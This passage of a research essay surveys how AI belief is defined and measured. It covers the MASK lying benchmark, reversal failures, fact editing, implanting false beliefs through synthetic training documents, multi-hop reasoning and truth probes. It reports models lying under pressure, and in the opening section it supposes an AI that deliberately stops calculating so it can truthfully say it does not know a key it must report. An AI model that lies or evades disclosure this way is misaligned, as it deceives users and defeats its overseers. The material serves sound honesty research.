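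### What changes if belief is explicit

Another solution keeps van Ditmarsch's three kinds of announcement but replaces closed belief with explicit or algorithmic belief. An AI then believes a claim only if the claim is on its list of sentences or its procedure outputs "Yes" for it. The AI that miscalculates is truthful when it says 89. An AI whose procedure outputs "?" is bluffing if it says 89 and truthful if it says that it does not know. The table shows how this changes the three verdicts and what new loophole each change opens.

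| Case | Closed belief | Explicit or algorithmic belief | New loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI miscalculates and says 89 | It lies | It makes an honest mistake | It can avoid lying by not checking a convenient answer |
| An AI that knows the key tells a user with the definition that it is 89 | The user cannot believe this and keep the definition | The user can believe both, so the AI can deceive them | The AI can say that it expected the user to check |
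| The AI states only the definition | It discloses the key | It discloses the key only if the user can work it out | The AI can avoid finding the key, and so have nothing to disclose |

The last loophole is the most serious. If an operator requires an AI to report any key it finds, an AI that wants to hide the key could stop after 20 divisions and truthfully say that it does not know the key. We could close the loophole by counting the AI as believing anything it could work out in three more divisions. But if it then made a mistake in one of those divisions and sincerely reported 89, we would again have to call it a liar.

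It seems better to use two notions of belief. We should judge whether the AI lied by what it actually concluded, and whether it disclosed enough by what it could easily have worked out. Whether it stopped dividing to avoid the answer is a question about intention. We could apply the test from Ward and colleagues and ask whether it would have kept dividing if it were guaranteed never to have to report the result.

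### The MASK benchmark

Researchers who test language models for lying cannot assume that a model believes every consequence of what it has learned. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. Under its definition of lying, a model lies if it says something that differs from this belief in order to get someone to accept what it says.

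The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. In most examples, neutral prompts also ask about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. Another language model extracts a claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and so cannot have lied. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

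Among the leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier responses, using follow-up prompts meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases.

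If a model miscalculated and said 89 both in neutral conditions and under pressure, MASK would correctly count it as honest but inaccurate. But if the model guessed 89 when asked neutrally, then reasoned longer under pressure and found 83, MASK would label the second answer a lie because it differed from the recorded belief, even though the model had only worked out the answer. MASK mostly avoids this problem because it tests facts that models can recall.

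One group, about 27 per cent of the examples, has no neutral questions. In this group the prompt states the fact, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes it. This attributes an implicit belief to the model, which is reasonable when the fact is stated outright. If the prompt gave only the definition of the key, the same assumption would count a miscalculation as a lie.

MASK also has a version of the loophole about avoiding calculation. Its honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and cases of "no belief" raise the score. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, acknowledges this and reports that such cases make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent across models. In the examples with neutral questions, a model that never gave consistent neutral answers could never be counted as lying. *Code World Model Preparedness Report*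 (2026) therefore also uses a normalised score, which counts only cases where the evaluators can identify what the model knows. The report gives an honesty score of about 45 per cent for Code World Model and 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

Some later models have done much better. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard as of September 2025, the "thinking" version of Claude Sonnet 4 has an honesty score of 95.3 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for Mistral Medium 3. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post from June 2026, previews tests of seven newer models. Most still follow the trend towards less honesty with more computing power, but two are far more honest than that trend would suggest. Developers can also raise the score by altering a model's internal activity as it writes. Three such methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without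 Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent.

It is less clear how much MASK reveals about deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a multi-step social deduction game, and finds no statistically significant relationship. The benchmark also covers only false statements, not omissions or misleading truths. Even so, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies and uses MASK to measure it. xAI had earlier set a limit of 50 per cent on this rate in its safety framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, points out that a week after setting the limit, the company announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI had already written in that model's documentation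 that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

### Why individual statements are hard to label

Anyone who builds a deception detector needs individual examples with reliable labels, whereas a benchmark can give a useful average even if some of its labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples because labelling a statement as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and wants. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may similarly only be producing a learned response. To tell whether the model is deceiving strategically,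 we would have to find out whether it would act differently if the listener had different beliefs.

Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping a calm face. MASK would label the answer dishonest, whereas Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line on stage is not lying, because the actor does not intend the audience to believe it.

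A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But when they told Gemini to stop role-playing in MASK scenarios, it almost always gave its real identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, comparing its claim to be Qwen with what it says in a neutral context would wrongly label a sincere statement as a lie.

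Evaluators sometimes disagree about whether a model has made a statement. In one MASK example, a model continues a user's draft that says George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The benchmark labels the model as not having committed itself to the claim, but a detector described in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) counts extending the claim as asserting it. Disagreements of this kind account for 11 of the 13 false positives from one version of the detector on that part of the benchmark.

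Testing for known falsehoods instead of deception would avoid questions about the model's intentions, but not about its beliefs. If the model's written reasoning contains "8051 = 83 × 97" and the model then says that the key is 89, that is good evidence of a lie. But models do not always write down the reasoning that leads to their answers, so the absence of the equation would not show that the model had not found the factors.

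Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we know that it wants food or safety. We are usually unsure what a language model wants as well as what it believes. In a conversation it also only produces text, and when two of its statements conflict, it may be unclear which reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying systems that act as well as talk. If an AI tells the user that the key is 89 and then types 83 into the keypad itself, we have good evidence that it lied. If it types 89, it may have miscalculated or may be keeping up the lie.

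## Whether language models accept what follows from what they accept

MASK takes a language model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises a much stricter notion, based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that no belief stands alone. In this stricter sense, a model believes p only if it has high confidence in p and in everything that p implies, and has no belief that implies not-p. A model that accepts the definition of the key but has not factored 8051 would therefore not believe the definition. It would not believe anything else either, since every claim entails every truth of arithmetic. No actual model therefore believes anything in this sense, but one can still test how far a model falls short of it.

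Experimenters usually give a model some facts, through training or in the prompt, and then ask about a consequence. A model can miss the consequence for at least three reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Why the model misses the consequence | What should help | Formal model that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| It has not stored the fact in a form that the question can use | Putting the fact in the prompt | A list of sentences |
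| The inference takes more computation than the model is allowed | Letting it write out its reasoning | Algorithmic knowledge |
| The wording changes its answer to an equivalent question | Asking in other words | An access table |

These tests do not always separate the causes cleanly. Written reasoning, for example, can also help a model retrieve a fact it has stored.

### Facts that work in only one direction

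If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often fail to make this step. They fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained the finished model further, on short statements about invented celebrities. After training on statements that put the description before the name, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. After training on statements that put the name first, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

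Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained.

The models did understand what reversal involves, since GPT-4 could reverse a statement that was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared fine-tuning with prompting by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity facts both ways. Its accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero after fine-tuning but nearly perfect when the whole training set was in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to word order in training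 and rules out a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

One remedy is to derive the consequences in advance. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the documents in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. Accuracy on reversals rose to about the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. In the sentence-list model, this adds the missing sentences to the list.

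Another remedy is to hide parts of each sentence during training and make the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two methods of this kind. On the celebrity facts, accuracy rose from near zero to 86.4 per cent with one and 45.0 per cent with the other. But accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the first name from the rest of the sentence. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked like separate entries, with no simple operation linking them, though Coda-Forno and colleagues allow that a more complicated link might exist. The finding fits a sentence-list account of belief well, because "A is B" and "B is A" are true in the same possible worlds, yet the model can have either without the other.

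Newer models have stored far more facts, but they still can't always recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing part when given the text that leads up to it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it is usually right on each of four differently phrased questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but did not otherwise know.

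Reversed questions remained harder than direct ones, but the difference disappeared in multiple-choice tests. A sentence list is too crude to describe this result because it can only include a fact or leave it out. Elga and Rayo's access table does better because it can show a fact as available for recognising the right answer but not for producing it. In their similar example, Jack recognised his neighbour's name but could not produce it.

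### Edited and implanted facts

When an agent changes one belief, it should also change the beliefs that depend on it. If the operator replaces 8051 with 8023 in the definition of the key, the key becomes 71, and an agent that accepts the new definition should stop typing 83. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by altering a fact stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic tests of these "ripple effects", in 2024.

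*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new person when asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since both refer to Prince. A further test covers facts that follow from the relation itself, such as that Prince is a sibling of the new person. *SUIT* (2025) reports how often three editing methods passed these tests after 100 separate edits.

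| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person under another name | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Further fact about the new sibling | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Consequence of the relation itself | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Same person under a description | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT always carried the edit over to Prince's full name, but never to a description that the model had to resolve first. Even the middling scores may overstate how well the methods work. According to *PropMEND* (2025), the answer to 31.9 per cent of the benchmark's questions about consequences already appears in the edit, so a model could often get these right by repeating what it had just learned.

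Training on whole documents spreads a fact much further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, others were subtle technical errors, and a few were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if it were true, and fine-tuned the model on them together with ordinary web text. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

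Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models used an implanted claim in tasks that didn't mention it. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents gave answers that fitted the false claim in all three kinds of task, though the absurd claims had less effect. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Convincing prompts also affected distant inferences, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

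These results show that an implanted fact can influence answers several steps away. They are weaker evidence that the model worked out those steps, because the training documents covered each claim's background and possible implications as well as the claim itself. The variety of the documents was an important reason the facts spread to other answers. Training may therefore have implanted some of the consequences directly.

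Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models on the claims. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They had it look for errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up their claims, while models trained on the documents usually kept theirs and sometimes argued back. The absurd claims were again the exception. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

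In Hintikka's model, an agent that holds both views must believe everything. An access table avoids this by using one row for solving problems and another for criticising texts, as it did for Andy and his London street.

More reasoning did not reliably expose the contradictions. Slocum and colleagues asked the reasoning model Qwen3-32B for up to 30 steps of critical thought, or set an exact length for its reasoning, and this hardly affected its acceptance of the implanted claims. When reasoning about baking cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. Extra computation helps an agent find a consequence only if the agent uses it to look for that consequence. In these transcripts, a model that reached a conclusion early rarely reversed it.

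### Two steps without writing the first one down

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to identify Russ's spouse and then recall where that person was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 trios of a person, a spouse and a city, and fine-tuned four models on the separate facts. For 450 of the trios, training also included the two-step question with its answer. The models learned the individual facts and could usually answer new two-step questions if they wrote out the spouse's name first, but all four, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

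A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so an immediate answer allows only a limited number of operations in sequence. If the first fact is stored in a later layer than the second, the model finds the spouse too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training earlier layers on the first facts and later layers on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance. They suspect instead that the model represents the spouse in a form that suits printing the name but not looking up another fact. Writing the name solves this because the model then reads it as input.

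Llama 3 8B did answer some two-step questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also answered some when it had learned one of the facts in its original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it an invented person's favourite programming language and asked who created that language. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it had always combined them, it could have answered about 64 per cent of the two-step questions, but it answered about 20 per cent.

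Larger and newer models do much better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tests models on combinations of real facts they are unlikely to have memorised, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
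|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the Claude and Gemini scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more tokens to process before it answered. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two steps and 18 per cent on three. The numbers contain no information about the answer and so rule out no possible worlds, which means the gain must come from the additional computation. This is how an agent with algorithmic knowledge should behave when its time limit rises. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

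OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) tests Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times and requiring an answer without any reasoning first. In one group of questions, the models must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and changing only the description of the city adds steps.

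| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates the limit at four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol when some of the facts are fairly rare. The test was informal and had few questions, but the decline within the group is hard to explain by missing knowledge, because a model that can answer about Belgrade presumably also knows where Einstein was born. As with the agent that stops after 20 divisions, whether the model reaches the answer depends on how many steps the answer requires.

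Astra is a looped transformer, so it runs its input through some of its layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this helps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that small models, looped or not, answered almost no two-step questions whose middle link had never appeared in a two-step training example. They then built looped models that pass the middle link to the second loop in the form the model uses for an input word. Two of three versions became almost perfect, which fits the explanation Balesni and colleagues proposed, but only when trained on the answers alone. When the models were trained on every word, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models could still recall both facts.

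In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even the best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50 per cent on a two-step question about birth years when every fact was in the prompt. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, and the models lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

### Accepting axioms and believing theorems

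Mathematics provides a much larger example of the same limit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The model had to find proofs of the new theorems through long calculations. It made no new observations while it did so, and the possible worlds compatible with its information were the same at the end as at the start. The difference was that it had computed more. On Hintikka's account, however, a model that accepts the usual axioms believes every theorem that follows from them before it starts work. If that were so, anyone could have obtained the new theorems just by asking the model whether they were true, and the calculations would have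 added nothing. The model accepted the same axioms for the more than 3,600 other problems but reported no results, although the axioms presumably settle many of them.

The released model differed from its predecessors in both its training and how long it could work, so the 372 results do not measure how much each difference contributed. But better training also helps only by giving the model a better procedure for finding proofs, as the difference-of-squares shortcut does for factoring 8051.

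OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, *Retraction Watch* reported. The algorithmic model also allows for such errors, since an agent's procedure need not be sound.

### Equivalent questions with different answers

The two job applicants have nothing to calculate or look up, but the wording still affects what they expect. Finding a similar effect in a language model requires questions where missing facts and long inferences can't explain the errors. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) came close. It tested 15 models on prompts in which a user states a belief in the first person, for example that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to repeat it.

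The models were right 92.1 per cent of the time when the stated belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes replied that it could not determine what the user believed. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 80.7 per cent when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else. This difference does not strictly violate closure under equivalence, because "I believe this" and "Mary believes this" are not equivalent claims. But the inference has the same form and number of steps in both cases, so the difference must come from how the models responded to the wording. The models date from 2024, so these figures may not describe current ones.

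Phrasing can also change a model's answer to a plain factual question. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it gets both phrasings right. In their 2026 results, even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often fail this test without reasoning, but the test also includes reversed questions, so the failures can't all be attributed to phrasing.

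Researchers can check forecasts in the same way before anyone knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, a 50 per cent chance that it will not. These add up to 110 per cent, so a trader who bet against the model at those odds could profit whatever happened, as with inconsistent prices in a market for sentences. The model should also never give the bill a higher chance of passing by June than by December. Passing such tests does not make a forecaster accurate, since one that answers 50 per cent to every question and its negation passes the first test.

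If the two questions appear in the same prompt, the model can get its second answer by subtracting the first from 100 per cent, so consistent answers show only that it can subtract. If its answers agree within one conversation but conflict across two, an access table describes the model best.

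## Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity

When a language model gives conflicting answers in two conversations, the answers alone are not enough to determine what it believes. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for every token, sometimes many thousands long. If the network internally marks claims as true or false, the lists should differ between claims it accepts and claims it rejects, and a simple program might learn to detect the difference.

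### Training a probe

A probe is a program that takes the activations from one place in the network and outputs a number between 0 and 1. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual way to train one. Researchers label a set of statements as true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations at the last token, which can carry information from the whole statement. They then adjust the probe, which receives only these activations and not the statement itself, until its outputs match the labels.

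Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an experiment of this kind by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, using Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on several topics, such as animals and cities, and tested them on a topic they had left out. The probes were right 69 to 97 per cent of the time. But the training statements included hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

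| Training data | Scientific facts, negated | Companies, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes scored 81 to 83 per cent for facts and 72 to 77 per cent for companies on the unnegated sentences. They did little better than guessing on the negated ones, even after training on the unnegated version of every test sentence.

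More varied training data would probably help with negation, but labels create a deeper problem. Researchers can only label uncontroversial claims, and among those, the true ones are also easy to verify online and widely believed. A probe could learn to detect any of these properties and still score well. It could also predict accurately which claims are true without tracking what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an investor who forecasts the stock market well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong about it. The investor's forecasts are accurate, but they are not what the uncle believes.

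### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is 8051 equal to 83 × 97? Yes" and "Is 8051 equal to 83 × 97? No".

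The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe on what remains. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two halves of a pair, training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, so a probe could minimise that term alone by outputting one half for everything. The second term penalises this by pushing the smaller output towards zero.

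| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1 even if the model is only 60 per cent confident, so the outputs are not the model's degrees of belief. The last two rows also have the same total, so CCS can separate the answers into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling of the two groups gave the higher accuracy.

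Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for CCS, 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS remained accurate, at 83.8 per cent. This seemed to show that CCS could recover what a model knew when its answers were wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so accuracy may have fallen only because the prompts were unfamiliar.

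Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model can evaluate a claim and does so while processing it. CCS therefore tests for something closer to explicit than to implicit belief. If a model has read the definition of the key but has not factored 8051, its activations need not contain anything that marks "the key is 83" as true.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS condition is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it does not. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total CCS loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

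A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its score, provided the second term treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the new one, we replace both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 minus their values. The theorems show that these rival probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple probe could compute them.

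Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that CCS training sometimes finds a feature other than the intended one. They used movie reviews and DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. A third prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except when they concerned companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

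Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the version with Alice's stated opinion, in which the probe only detects whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. But another result also suggests that the consistency condition has little effect on what CCS finds. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which activations vary most makes much the same predictions as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a repair, points out that CCS removes the difference in wording and then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

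When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to simple sentences and their negations, the probes almost satisfied the condition but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. Probes at the last layer gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction step should have hidden.

### Four standards for a belief

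*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy.** The probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- **Coherence.** The readings should roughly obey the probability axioms, cover combinations such as "A and C", and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
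- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation to decide what to output.

Use is the hardest to test, because nobody fully understands how a model arrives at its output. Researchers can alter the activations and check how the output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation as a belief. There is already some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities can differ between sentences with and without "not".

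Full coherence would require logical omniscience. A fully coherent model would be certain of the factors of 8051, so a model that had not worked them out would fail a test of full coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by asking only that a model be coherent enough, as people are. But a single coherence score would treat very different failures alike. Suppose one model gives 95 per cent to "the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" and 25 per cent to "the key is 83". Another gives 95 per cent to "the key is 83" and 25 per cent to "it is not the case that the key is not 83". The gap is 70 points in both, but the first model may not have factored the number, while the second cannot handle negation.

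A better standard would limit how much confidence a model may lose at each easy step. Suppose that whenever C follows from A in one easy step, a model may be at most 5 points less confident of C than of A. A model that is 95 per cent sure of A must then be at least 90 per cent sure of C. After 20 steps the permitted losses add up to 100 points, so the standard sets no minimum confidence for consequences that remote. This avoids the problem that Bjerring and Skipper found with exact closure, where a chain of easy steps leads to omniscience. We still have to decide which steps are easy for a given model. The test can also change what it measures, because a probe needs the model to process a sentence. A model that reads "8051 = 83 × 97" is given the factors and may check them for the first time.

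At the other extreme, requiring only that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1 excludes almost nothing. Stronger conditions exclude some rivals, such as "true and widely believed", which fails for an obscure truth because neither the truth nor its negation has both properties. But even a perfectly coherent feature may not be the model's belief. The feature "true in w3", where w3 is the possible world in which the key is 89 and the vault is locked, obeys every probability axiom, although the model may have no inclination to believe that the key is 89. A consistent fictional character's beliefs do too. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to defeat methods that add further consistency conditions, since representing what other people believe helps a model predict text. Coherence tests can therefore rule out a bad probe, but identifying the model's own beliefs depends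 on accuracy and use.

The requirement about rephrasing raises a similar difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which a competent model should treat alike. If the requirement covered every pair of sentences true in the same possible worlds, it would also cover "8051 = 83 × 97" and "1 + 1 = 2". Even with an easy pair, different probe readings do not always mean the probe is faulty. If a model represents a 40 per cent chance of success more favourably than a 60 per cent chance of failure, an accurate probe should show the difference. Researchers could check whether the model's decisions shift with the wording in the same way.

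### How finely to describe what a model believes

Many probes look for a concept, such as *cat*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that safety researchers also need to know which claims a system represents and what attitude it takes to them. For example, finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active does not reveal whether the system represents an order to kill people or an order not to. If it represents a war, it matters whether it believes the war has started or has the goal of starting it.

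Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a program would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only the occurrent ones, those active at the time. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, while inactive beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

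Restricting the log in this way removes most of the unwanted disjunctions, but we must still decide when two entries are different. Chalmers describes a standard view on which propositions are built from concepts, somewhat as sentences are built from words. He also allows attitudes whose content is a set of possible worlds, such as an animal's map-like sense of place. Sets of worlds are too coarse for the vault, because the goal of printing the smaller prime factor of 8051 and the goal of printing 83 would share one entry.

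Recording beliefs as sentences can divide them too finely. Chalmers cites evidence that a method for editing facts in language models handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately, and a log with one entry per word would often list the same belief twice. A reasonable rule is to separate two entries when the system can act on one without being able to act on the other. By this rule, the two goals at the vault are separate until the program finds the factors. Beliefs about "cheese" and "fromage" would also need separate entries if a model could use a fact in English but not in French.

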